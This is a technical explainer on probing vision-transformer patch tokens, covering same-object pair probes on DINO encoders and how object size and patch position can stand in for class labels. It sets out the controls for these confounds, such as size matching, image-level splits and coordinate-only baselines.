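Covert and colleagues built the test to evaluate locality alignment, which trains an existing encoder a little further. The goal is that when some of its patch tokens are removed, a small network can use the rest to reconstruct what the original encoder outputs when the same patches are hidden. The table gives average recall in percent for some of the encoders. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP is the predecessor of SigLIP2.

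| Encoder | Local | Global | Local, after alignment | Global, after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet classes | 43.5 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 44.6 | 52.6 | 46.3 | 54.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 46.1 | 55.1 | 52.7 | 57.8 |
| SigLIP SO400M, 384 pixels | 50.3 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| MAE ViT-B | 39.5 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 50.2 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 55.6 |

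Newer encoders have replaced most of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The design of the probe matters more for labelling. The scores in the table come from a two-layer transformer that reads all of the encoder's tokens, so they measure how well the classes at a position can be predicted from all the tokens together. Covert and colleagues also tried linear probes and small networks that read only the patch's own token. These scored far lower, even after alignment. A claim about single tokens would have to be based on those lower scores.

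Two further tests measured how much the local score depends on the patch tokens. In the first, the probe could read only the class token, or the average token for encoders without one. Performance fell clearly, whereas it would have changed little if every token held the same summary of the image. Covert and colleagues conclude that the encoders' output keeps information about individual patches, even in CLIP, whose training did not require it.

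The second test kept all the patch tokens but removed the position vectors the probe normally adds, and it moved the tokens away from the slots where the probe makes its predictions. The probe therefore had to infer which part of the image each token came from. Performance fell again, but by less. One likely reason is that the final tokens keep some of the position information that the encoder adds at its input.

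Part of the drop in the first test can also be explained by the smaller input, since a single vector holds less information than 196 vectors, whether or not they are local. A fairer comparison would give the probe the same number of tokens as before, but take them from random positions while keeping the labels in place.

### Same object or different object

Neither class labels nor unions of classes can separate the two dogs, so researchers label pairs of patches. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, by Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, gives another reason to look at pairs. It reports that the class token's attention in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, often lands on places without an object. It argues that the class token, by summarising the whole image, dilutes object information that is present in the relations between patches.

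*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* labels a pair 1 if both patches belong to the same object and 0 if they don't. In each pass over the training data, it draws 64 patches at random from every ADE20K image, which gives 2,016 different pairs. The main probe takes the two tokens $x$ and $y$ and computes

$$p = \sigma\left(x^\top W y + b\right)$$

where $W$ is a symmetric matrix that the probe learns along with $b$. The formula multiplies entries of one token by entries of the other, so the output can depend on how well the tokens match.

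A linear probe can't reliably separate same-object pairs from mixed pairs, because it scores a pair by $w \cdot x + w \cdot y$. Suppose all tokens of the larger dog equal $a$ and all tokens of the smaller dog equal $b$. A pair from the larger dog scores $2\,w \cdot a$, a pair from the smaller dog scores $2\,w \cdot b$, and a mixed pair scores $w \cdot a + w \cdot b$, which is halfway between them. The mixed pair therefore can't score lower than both, whatever $w$ is. The linear probe also did clearly worse than the main probe in the paper's experiments.

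The paper also tried to answer the question through classes. One probe predicts a class distribution for each patch, and the pair's score is the probability that two independent draws from these distributions agree:

$$p = \sum_k p_k(x)\,p_k(y)$$

This works when an image contains a dog and a person but fails when it contains two dogs. The main probe did better, and the paper concludes that the tokens also distinguish between objects of the same class. Some of that advantage might come from position, since nearby patches are more likely to belong to the same object.

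The main probe reaches 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". This overall figure doesn't show how well the probe recognises same-object pairs, which make up 27.4% of the total. It could be finding anywhere from 64% of them, if all its errors are on same-object pairs, to 100%, if all its errors are on different-object pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair would show how well it does on each.

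A second baseline, which applies a cut-off to the distance between the two patches' embeddings, scored 77.2%, slightly higher than the 76.3% for the probe on an encoder trained with ImageNet labels. The paper's main results put MAE well above the 72.6% baseline, but a caption in the appendix describes it as close to that baseline, so the comparison between training methods is less certain than the DINOv2 result.

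How the masks became patch labels is also unclear. The appendix explains the cropping, the padding and the sampling of patches, but it gives no coverage rule and doesn't say what happens to walls, floors and sky. Anyone who wants to reproduce the labels has to look for these choices in the code that accompanies the paper. The treatment of the surroundings can change the baseline enormously, as the picture with the two dogs shows:

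| Treatment of the grass | Pairs | Same-object pairs | Score for always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as one object | 19,110 | 10,461 | 45% |
| Belongs to no object, so its pairs are "different" | 19,110 | 591 | 97% |
| Ignored | 1,485 | 591 | 60% |

The 72.6% figure for ADE20K suggests that the paper either counts surroundings such as walls and sky as objects or leaves them out. If their patches stayed in the pool but counted as no object, a single object would have to fill about 52% of an image to produce 27.4% same-object pairs, and several smaller objects together would have to fill even more.

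The overall score is also a poor measure of whether a probe can separate two objects of the same class, so same-class pairs need a separate score. Only 144 pairs have one patch on each dog. A probe that treats both dogs as one object but makes no other mistakes loses 0.8 points of accuracy if the grass counts as an object and 9.7 points if the researcher ignores the grass.

The paper tests such pairs in a composed picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the early and middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe became better at grouping the patches of each object. In later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together as one object, and by the last layer many pairs with one patch on each of the two identical cars scored close to 1. Position became harder to read from the tokens at about the same depth, which may explain why the probe grouped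 the cars together, since identical cars differ in little besides position.

These results come from a few constructed images, but they suggest checking more than one layer before concluding that an encoder doesn't separate objects. On a picture of several cars, the last layer would look fine with class labels but poor with instance labels, even though the cars might still be separable at layer 18, where the probe did best on ADE20K.

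To test whether the encoder's output depends on this information, the paper shuffled the part of each layer-18 token that its probe reads between patches. For new segmentation probes trained on the altered tokens, overlap with the correct masks fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. Averaging that part across each object's patches, instead of shuffling it, raised the overlap for individual objects from 35.1% to 37.0% and lowered it for classes from 44.1% to 43.6%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the averaging used the correct masks, so the altered tokens already contained some of the answer.

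## When object size stands in for class

Size alone could separate the target from the other dog in the picture with two dogs, and it can also separate classes. A bus usually fills more of a photograph than a ball does, so a probe meant to tell buses from balls can score well by detecting the object's size, or by always answering with the class that has more patches.

### How much sizes differ

COCO divides objects into small (below 32 by 32 pixels), medium (up to 96 by 96 pixels) and large (above that). *Augmentation for small object detection* (Kisantal, Wojna and colleagues, 2019) counts the objects of each size in COCO's training images.

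| Size | Share of objects | Share of total object area | Share of images with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 41.4% | 1.2% | 51.8% |
| Medium | 34.4% | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Large | 24.2% | 88.6% | 82.3% |

An average large object has about 120 times the area of an average small one. If a researcher pools all object patches, almost nine in ten come from a quarter of the objects. The true share is probably even higher on a coarse grid, where the more-than-half rule leaves most small objects without a patch.

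Other datasets have different mixes of object sizes. *Revisiting Human-in-the-Loop Object Retrieval with Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) reports that 74.7% of COCO's objects cover less than 6.25% of the image, or about 12 patches in a 14 by 14 grid, compared with 44% in PASCAL VOC. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that 43% of the boxes around objects in Open Images, a large collection of web photographs, cover less than 1% of the image, and that COCO is similar. Its description of the boxes in the ImageNet challenge implies that only about 10% are that small. The mix also depends on how the images are annotated. *LVIS* (2019) annotates COCO's own images more thoroughly, and its share of objects that fill most of an image is about a tenth of COCO's.

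For a probe, differences in object size between classes matter more than the overall mix of sizes. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) sorted COCO's objects by their share of the image and divided them into five groups with equal numbers of objects. The top group, with objects above 9.3% of the image, contains 77% of the aeroplanes and 73% of the pizzas. If size were unrelated to class, both figures would be 20%. An object in the top group is therefore 3.9 times as likely to be an aeroplane as one picked at random from all of COCO's objects. Wang and colleagues explain that COCO has few pictures of distant planes in the sky and many close-ups of planes on the ground.

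Size can also vary with attributes within a class. In COCO images, the person fills 26.8% of the image on average when the captions mention a man but no woman, and 13.8% when they mention a woman but no man. A probe for perceived gender could use this size difference as a cue.

In ADE20K, most pixels don't belong to countable objects. Zhou and colleagues report that 35 classes such as wall, sky and road cover 60.9% of the pixels, and the benchmark's 115 object classes cover 31.8%. The benchmark's class list, *objectInfo150.txt*, gives each class's share of all pixels and the number of images that contain it. If a class makes up a fraction $r$ of all pixels and appears in $m$ of the 20,210 training images, it fills on average a fraction of roughly $20{,}210\,r/m$ of each image that contains it.

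| Class | Share of all pixels | Training images with the class | Average share of those images | Patches in a 14 by 14 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 2.31% | 1,906 | 24% | 48 |
| Sofa | 0.65% | 1,191 | 11% | 22 |
| Aeroplane | 0.07% | 135 | 10% | 21 |
| Person | 1.60% | 5,075 | 6% | 12 |
| Lamp | 0.26% | 3,089 | 1.7% | 3.3 |
| Streetlight | 0.07% | 1,989 | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Clock | 0.02% | 775 | 0.5% | 1.0 |

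(The last two columns are estimates. They treat all images as equally large and count all objects of a class in an image together, which may be why ADE20K's balls come out at 7% of the image, the same as its buses.)

### How a probe can detect size

To classify whole objects, a researcher has to combine each object's tokens into one vector. Summing the tokens makes the vector's length depend on the number of patches. If the tokens of an object with $n$ patches have mean $\mu$, their sum is $n\mu$, so the vector of a 60-patch bus is 20 times as long as that of a 3-patch ball with the same mean.

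Averaging removes this factor but leaves a subtler clue. Suppose that each entry of a token varies around its mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two tokens of the same object have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With uncorrelated tokens, this variance is $0.33\,\sigma^2$ for the ball and $0.017\,\sigma^2$ for the bus, so the balls' vectors scatter far more widely. If the entries are normally distributed and both classes have the same mean, a linear probe can classify 65% of a balanced set correctly by putting its boundary to one side of the mean and labeling everything beyond it "ball". A probe that can use the length of the vector gets nearly all objects right if the vector has several hundred independent entries. Real tokens of one object resemble each other, which weakens the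 effect. At $\rho = 0.5$, the variances are $0.67\,\sigma^2$ and $0.51\,\sigma^2$.

Researchers have observed both effects in text. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) averaged the vectors of a sentence's words and found that a classifier could predict the sentence's length from the average. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier did not depend much on which words the sentence contained. According to the paper, one of the main reasons it could predict length was that the average's norm shrank as sentences got longer. In *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (2018), the norm grew with length instead, as it does for a sum.

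Rescaling all vectors to the same length is only a partial remedy, because the directions of the small objects' vectors still scatter more.

A probe that classifies one token at a time can't count an object's patches, but the token may still contain information about the object's size. Small objects, such as balls, consist mostly of boundary patches, so a probe could learn to label patches that contain an edge as balls. Attention may also add information to the token about how far the object extends.

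### Sampling by patch, object or image

Suppose a dataset has 100 buses of 60 patches each and 100 balls of 3 patches each. That makes 6,300 object patches, of which 6,000 show a bus. A probe that always answers "bus" is right for 95% of them. Its average accuracy over the two classes is only 50%, because it gets every bus patch right and every ball patch wrong.

The researcher can also change which patches enter the test. Suppose each image contains either one bus or four balls, and there are 100 bus images and 25 ball images. The table compares the constant answer with a probe that correctly classifies 98% of bus patches and 40% of ball patches.

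| Patches used | Bus patches | Ball patches | Always "bus" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 300 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| One per image | 100 | 25 | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| One per object | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | 69.0% |

On the full set of patches, the probe scores no better than always giving the same answer, even though it recognises two balls in five. Sampling by object reveals the difference. Sampling by image doesn't fully remove the effect of size, because if an image contains one bus and one ball, a randomly chosen object patch comes from the bus 95% of the time. The resulting score also depends on how many objects share an image.

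This choice can matter a lot in real datasets such as ADE20K, where aeroplanes and streetlights each make up 0.07% of the pixels. A pool of all patches would contain roughly equal numbers of each if every pixel counted. But streetlights appear in 15 times as many images, so taking one patch per class from each image would give 15 streetlight patches for every aeroplane patch.

Sampling also affects training. A probe trained on all 6,300 patches learns that bus patches are 20 times as common, so it answers "ball" only when a token is at least 20 times as typical of a ball as of a bus. To correct this without throwing patches away, the researcher can weight the loss. A patch on an object with $n_o$ patches, from a class with $N_k$ objects, gets the weight

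$$w = \frac{1}{N_k\,n_o}$$

Every object in a class then has the same influence, and so does every class.

Classifiers can use fewer patches without losing much accuracy. Zaher and colleagues trained a classifier on DINOv2 features to find images of a given class, using either one quarter of each image or all four. With averaged tokens, all four quarters were slightly better (0.676 against 0.663 on COCO, where 1 is a perfect retrieval score). When the encoder processed each quarter as a separate picture, a single quarter was better, at 0.683 against 0.651. The experiment compares large regions rather than single patches and doesn't isolate object size, so it is only rough guidance for a probe.

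Averaging accuracy over classes instead of pixels can change which model ranks higher. Among the older segmentation networks that Zhou and colleagues tested on ADE20K, Cascade-SegNet classified 71.8% of pixels correctly and FCN-8s 71.3%, but FCN-8s had the higher accuracy averaged over classes, at 40.3% against 37.9%. Zhou and colleagues caution that pixel accuracy mostly reflects a few large classes such as wall and floor. A probe's accuracy over all patches also mostly reflects the large classes.

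### Splitting by image

Training and test patches must come from different images. If a researcher shuffles all 6,300 patches and puts 80% into the training set, a test patch from a bus has on average 47 other patches of the same bus in the training set. The probe can recognise that particular bus by its paint or the light on it without learning anything about buses. A test patch from a ball has on average only 1.6 other patches of the same ball in the training set, so the leak helps the class with larger objects more.

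The data should be split by photograph, not just by object. Tokens carry information about the whole image, so two objects in one photograph may share clues unrelated to their class. For the same reason, near-duplicate photographs, frames of the same video and overlapping crops belong on the same side of the split.

Even with a clean split, 60 patches of one bus are not 60 independent tests. If $r$ is the correlation between the probe's successes on patches of the same object, $n$ patches are worth about

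$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. At $r = 0.5$, the 60 patches of a bus are worth 2 and the 3 patches of a ball are worth 1.5. For an accuracy of 90% on the 6,000 bus patches, the standard error is then about 2.1 points, where a calculation that treats all patches as independent would give 0.4. An easier way to get an honest error is to resample whole images at random many times and see how much the score varies.

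### Controls for size

The simplest control is a classifier that predicts an object's class from its patch count alone. It uses the same coverage rule, training images, test images and sampling as the probe. With only a few classes, predicting the most common class for each range of counts is enough.

Suppose that 90 of 100 buses have more than 10 patches and 95 of 100 balls have 10 or fewer. A cut-off at 10 patches classifies 185 of the 200 objects correctly, or 92.5%. A probe that scores 94% on the same objects improves on the cut-off by only 1.5 percentage points. The probe might be using features such as wheels and windows rather than size, but its score is no evidence that it does. Beating the cut-off by a wide margin would be stronger evidence, although the probe might still rely partly on size.

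Taking a fixed number of patches from each object keeps the patch count from affecting sums and averages. With three patches per object, every ball in the earlier example is kept and each bus loses 57 patches. To make up for the loss, the researcher can repeat the draw several times and average the scores. Objects with fewer patches than the fixed number are excluded, so a low number is better. Three random patches from a bus still lie further apart than three from a ball, and more of them lie in the object's interior. Choosing neighbouring patches with similar coverage reduces both differences.

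A matched comparison goes further, because it compares only objects of similar size:

1. Count each object's patches and sort the objects into narrow size bins, such as 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 patches, with each limit belonging to only one bin.
2. In each bin, draw the same number of objects from each class. Drop bins that contain only one class.
3. Score the probe in each bin and average the scores, weighted by the number of objects.
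4. Run the count-only classifier on the matched objects. It should now score close to chance.

Using the 10-patch cut-off as the only boundary between bins leaves ten buses and ten balls in the lower bin and five of each in the upper one, a total of 30 of the example's 200 objects. With so few objects, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the researcher needs a much larger collection to detect a modest effect. Object sizes also vary within such wide bins, and the count-only classifier may still use those differences.

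Matched objects may be unusual for their class. The remaining large balls are close to the camera, and the small buses are far away. Wang and colleagues found that COCO's smaller aeroplanes appear more often with surfboards and in scenes with mountains or desert. Matching aeroplanes to smaller objects would therefore change their typical background as well as their size, and the probe could use the background instead of size.

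Results by object size are worth reporting whether or not the researcher matches classes on size. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests object detectors on degraded images, reports results separately for COCO's three size classes. These classes are too wide for patches. When an image shrinks from 640 to 224 pixels in width, the smallest "large" object has the area of 4.4 patches, so the class ranges from that size to the full grid. *Robust Onion* also sorts objects by the area of their bounding boxes, which can be many times the area of a thin diagonal object. Grouping objects by the number of patches they cover avoids both problems.

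Performance on small and large objects can differ widely from the overall average. Zhou and colleagues' better baseline for outlining individual objects in ADE20K had an average precision of 0.22 overall, but 0.07 on small objects and 0.36 on large ones.

### Size and distance in Singal's study

Large objects dominate even more when a probe judges pairs of patches. A 60-patch bus contains 1,770 pairs and a 3-patch ball contains 3, a ratio of 590 to 1. In a single-author preprint, Singal examined what a score dominated by large objects fails to show about the same-object probe. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs from each image and tested it on separate images.

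As mentioned earlier, same-object accuracy falls from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. This could be because patches of a large object are further apart, rather than because the encoder represents large objects poorly. Two patches of a 2 by 2 object are at most 1.4 patch widths from each other, while in an object of 20 by 20 patches the average distance is about 10.

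Singal grouped pairs by object size and by distance to separate the two explanations. The table shows the probability of "same object" that the probe assigned to same-object pairs in layer 6 of the large DINOv3 model. Distances are in patch widths.

| Distance | Objects of 8–16 patches | Objects of 16–32 patches | Objects of 32–64 patches | Objects of 64 or more patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
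| 3–6 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| 6–10 | 62% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| 10–15 | 59% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| 15–22 | 57% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 22–32 | – | 62% | 54% | 50% |

The columns nearly coincide at short distances. At 10 to 15 patch widths, the probability is 5 points lower for the largest objects than for the smallest, a modest difference next to the fall of 24 points with distance in the last column. Singal concludes that distance is the main variable and describes its effect with

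$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls and $c$ is the level at which it settles. On COCO, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The same pattern appeared with three kinds of probe and in CLIP. In MAE the probe could hardly tell same-object pairs from others in the first place, so there was no decay to measure.

The table doesn't fully explain the accuracy figures, though. Its smallest objects have 8 patches, so it doesn't cover the group that scored 97.5%. Also, the figures for the 8–16 group at long distances must come from long, thin objects or objects in several pieces, because no two patches in a compact 4 by 4 object are more than 4.2 patch widths apart.

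Another difficulty is that distance alone could explain the 36-point drop in accuracy with object size only if accuracy drops at least as much with distance. With the main type of probe, the average probability dropped between near and far pairs by 44 points in DINOv2 and 19 points in DINOv3, so the explanation would fit DINOv2 but not DINOv3. The paper doesn't specify which model produced the 36-point drop, and average probability is not the same measure as accuracy.

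Singal also used size matching to check an apparent effect of occlusion. Objects that ADE20K marks as partly hidden seemed to hold together better than fully visible ones, by 8 to 10 points. After matching on size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 points in DINOv2. Singal explains that the hidden objects tended to be larger and more central. But larger objects had lower accuracy in the earlier test, so their size should have made the hidden objects look worse. Perhaps the two tests used different measures, or position mattered more than size. The matched result is a good reason to distrust the original advantage, but the cause of that advantage remains unclear.

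The second effect was that the probe was less likely to separate two patches from different objects when both objects had the same class, such as two chairs. The gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it remained at 13.1 points after matching on size and 12.6 after matching on distance. A simpler classifier that measured only the similarity of the two tokens had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so general similarity accounts for less than half of the effect.

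On COCO, the size-matched gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects under 24 patches. Matching can thus remove a bias from the average while the gap still depends strongly on size, which is visible only when results are reported separately for each size bin.

Singal lists several limits. The distances are straight lines on the patch grid, which can differ a lot from the distance along a curved or irregular object. The value of $\lambda$ changes with the choice of probe and distance bins, so the decay itself is more certain than its range. The comparison with CLIP and MAE used one layer and one probe per model, and the occlusion test covered only ADE20K and the two DINO models. The study also doesn't establish why the probability falls with distance. Singal names how far attention reaches, how position is encoded and the shapes of the training masks among the possible causes,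 and proposes altering the position information as the next experiment.

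## When patch position stands in for class

An object's position in the photograph can predict its label, just as its size can. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a probe meant to find objects can score well by finding central patches. A probe meant to tell sky from road can likewise score well by distinguishing the top of the picture from the bottom.

This shortcut works only if two conditions both hold. Object patches must be more common at some grid positions than at others, and the tokens must contain position in a form that the probe can read.

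### What position alone can score

Suppose that 56% of patches in the central quarter of the grid are object patches, compared with 8% of all other patches. Then 20% of all patches are object patches, and a classifier that always predicts "background" is right 80% of the time. A classifier that predicts "object" for central patches and "background" elsewhere is right on 56% of the central quarter and 92% of the rest, or 83% overall.

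Three points may not seem like much, but accuracy hides most of what position gives away here. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random object patch gets a higher score than a random background patch, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, 70% of object patches are central, compared with 13.75% of background patches, so the classifier that uses only position reaches

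$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.70 \times 0.8625 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.70 \times 0.1375 + 0.30 \times 0.8625\right) = 0.78$$

A probe with an AUC of 0.85 on this dataset would be only 0.07 better than a classifier that never looks at the image.

### Where objects and classes lie

Real datasets show this pattern to different degrees. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, mapped the centres of the bounding boxes around labelled objects in ImageNet's validation images. Most lie near the middle, some along the horizontal and vertical axes, and few in the corners. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) mapped objects in COCO and found that they also cluster near the middle, with few near the edges.

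According to *The Open Images Dataset V4*, objects in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC are more centred than those in COCO. *LVIS* finds some centre bias in its own annotations and in those of COCO, Open Images and ADE20K, with objects in LVIS and ADE20K the most spread out. LVIS uses COCO's photographs, so the difference between the two probably comes from LVIS annotators marking more of the minor objects around the main subject. Within Open Images, validation objects are more centred than training objects, so a position map from one split may not fit the other.

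Large objects would make the labels depend on position even if photographers placed them at random. Fatima and colleagues found that the bounding boxes in ImageNet fill about half of the image on average. In a square image, a square object of that size is 71% as wide as the image, so it covers the middle 41% of the image's width and height wherever it sits within the frame. Patches in that middle area always show the object, while a corner patch shows it only if the object sits in that corner. For a probe, a map of how often each patch is an object patch is therefore more useful than a map of object centres.

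Object position also varies by class. Fatima and colleagues gave each ImageNet class a centre score, which is 1 minus the average distance between the object's centre and the image's centre, where distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Toyshops scored highest and volleyballs lowest. They also erased the objects, filled in the gaps and ran a classifier on the resulting images. Classes with small, off-centre objects tended to be easier to recognise from the background alone, although the correlation was weak. An off-centre position can therefore coincide with a background that reveals the class, and a probe may use either the position or the background.

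Cropping can increase the advantage of position. The central 224-pixel crop mentioned earlier is standard for ImageNet models, according to *ImageNet-Hard* (2023). It keeps the middle 420 by 420 pixels of a 640 by 480 photograph, or 57% of the area. If the photograph follows the pattern in the example, the former central quarter now fills 44% of the grid, and the share of object patches rises from 20% to 29%. Always answering "background" scores 71% and the position classifier scores 76%, so position now adds 5 points of accuracy instead of 3, while the AUC hardly changes.

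A much tighter crop would have the opposite effect. If it kept only the central quarter, each remaining position would hold an object patch 56% of the time, so position would not help predict the label. The position map therefore has to come from the cropped images. Discarding objects cut off by the crop's edge adds to the centre bias, because objects near the edge are the most likely to be discarded.

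For classes such as sky and floor, height in the picture matters more than distance from the middle. Zhou and colleagues mapped the most common class at each pixel position in ADE20K, and the map contains only sky, wall, building and floor. A classifier that always predicts the map's class at each position would be right on many patches. Averaged over the benchmark's 150 classes, however, its accuracy could be at most 4/150, or 2.7%, because it never predicts the other 146. Averaging over classes doesn't solve the problem for a probe that only separates sky from everything else, since ranking patches by height alone might give a high AUC.

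### How encoders represent position

Self-attention ignores the order of its inputs, so an encoder needs a positional encoding. DINOv2 adds its position vectors to the tokens once, before the first layer, which is called an absolute encoding. DINOv3 uses a rotary encoding. It adds nothing to the tokens but, in every layer, rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. For one such pair, with the two patches in rows $a$ and $b$,

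$$\left(R_{a\theta}\,q\right) \cdot \left(R_{b\theta}\,k\right) = q \cdot R_{(b-a)\theta}\,k$$

where $R$ stands for a rotation and $\theta$ sets its speed. The result depends only on how many rows lie between the patches, so it might seem that a rotary encoder's tokens couldn't reveal where in the image a patch is.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tested this with linear regressions that predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its token. Sky or ground in ordinary photographs could indicate a patch's height, so they used 100 electron-microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, along with 100 texture photographs and 100 images of random noise. They trained each regression on about 2.5% of an image's patches and tested it on the rest. The table gives $R^2$ for some of the encoders. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction,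 and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position.

| Encoder | Encoding | Training | Microscope images | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Absolute | Without labels | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, base | Absolute | Without labels | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small+ | Rotary | Without labels | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MAE, base | Absolute | Without labels | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
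| Encoder of Segment Anything | Absolute | As MAE, then on masks | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B | Absolute | ImageNet classes | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| CLIP, base | Absolute | Captions | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

DINOv3 has the highest scores despite its rotary encoding. Another rotary encoder, EVA02, scored only 0.09 on the microscope images, so the type of encoding doesn't determine the score by itself. Pawlowsky and colleagues also found a few entries in DINOv2's tokens that follow position almost regardless of the image. Some rise or fall with distance from the centre, which a linear probe can use to exploit centre bias.

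Unlike a patch-label probe, the regressions are trained and tested on the same image, so Pawlowsky and colleagues also applied some of them to other images. For the small DINOv2 model, $R^2$ fell from 0.80 on the microscope image used for training to 0.59 on another microscope image and 0.49 on a texture. Much of the position information therefore has the same form in every image, and a probe trained on many photographs can learn to use it.

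The low scores for ViT-B and CLIP are only partly reassuring. An image 700 pixels wide has about 2,500 patches of 14 pixels, so each regression trained on only about 60 of them. A patch-label probe may train on millions of tokens, so it could pick up a much fainter signal.

### How readability changes with depth

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) removed the position clues in image content differently, by shuffling an image's patches among the grid positions while leaving the positional encoding in place. Only the encoding could then reveal a token's position. A linear probe predicted the exact position out of 196, where chance accuracy is 0.5%. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent for four ViT-B encoders with absolute encodings, on the tokens entering each listed block (layers, counted from 0 to 11).

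| Training | Block 0 | Block 2 | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet classes, heavy augmentation | 100 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet classes, sharpness-aware minimisation | 99.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| DINO, without labels | 69.2 | 96.6 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 |

The first three encoders were all trained on class labels, yet their accuracy at block 11 ranges from 8% to 91%. This doesn't fit well with Pawlowsky and colleagues' conclusion that supervised encoders have much lower positional bias. The two papers used different models and measures, but the spread is a good reason to test the encoder being probed rather than infer its behaviour from its training.

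The rotary encoders in the same study start with no position information in their tokens and build it up through attention. By block 4, the probe predicted a patch's exact position correctly 16% to 32% of the time. Most of this accuracy comes from the image's border, where a patch has neighbours on only one side. Probes for a patch's row or column were right 95% to 100% of the time on the outermost patches but only 14% to 56% in the middle. Blocking attention to the class token and registers lowered accuracy on the outermost patches to between 72% and 91%, so those tokens help but aren't the main source of position information.

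*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a supervised ViT-B with the base DINOv2 model by splitting each token into three parts. If $z_s(x)$ is the token at grid position $s$ in image $x$, then

$$z_s(x) = \mu + p_s + c_s(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, $p_s$ is the difference between the average token at position $s$ and $\mu$, and $c_s(x)$ is whatever remains, which the paper calls content. It computes the averages from 5,000 ImageNet images. Linear probes recovered position from the whole tokens almost perfectly in the early layers and about 20% of the time in the last ones. In layers 5 to 8, accuracy was clearly higher for DINOv2. On the content part alone, it was at chance in every layer.

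Pawlowsky and colleagues, by contrast, found that $R^2$ for DINOv2 stays roughly constant through the layers. Both results can be right, since a late token may encode roughly where its patch is without identifying the exact square. A probe needs only a rough position to exploit centre bias, so low accuracy on exact positions doesn't rule out the shortcut.

Pawlowsky and colleagues report that individual entries in DINOv3 follow position more closely in later layers. *AutoRASOR* (2026) finds the same trend on 45 microscope images by comparing every token with one from the edge and one from the centre. *INSID3* (2026), which matches tokens between photographs, finds a much stronger positional bias in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. Differences in probe results between layers or encoders can therefore reflect how easily the probe can read position as well as differences in object information.

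### Coordinate baselines and matched positions

The coordinate-only classifier is the first control to run. For each grid position, the researcher computes the share of training images in which that patch is an object patch, then uses it as the position's score in every test image. As with the count-only classifier for size, the coverage rule, preprocessing and split must match the probe's. With few training images, averaging each share with those of neighbouring positions helps. A logistic regression on row and column also works, but it needs squared terms, because without them the score can only rise or fall across the image and can't peak in the middle.

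A simpler version has a precedent in object localisation. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives every image the same map, with the score at row $i$ and column $j$ equal to

$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-m)^2 + (j-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the middle row or column and $\sigma$ is a quarter of the image's width. Changing $\sigma$ leaves the order of the patches the same, so the AUC doesn't depend on it. A measured map is usually a tougher baseline because it also captures differences between top and bottom.

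As with size, a probe that beats the baseline may still rely partly on patch position. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.78 may still miss most objects near the edge of the image.

Position matching removes the advantage from the data. The researcher pairs each object patch with a background patch from the same grid position in another image, and drops patches that have no match. The 1,000 patches in the original example include 250 central ones, of which 140 are object and 110 background, and 750 outer ones, of which 60 are object and 690 background. If the share of object patches is the same at every position within each region, matching yields 110 pairs in the centre and 60 outside it. The remaining 340 patches are half object and half background at every position, so the coordinate-only classifier falls to 50% accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

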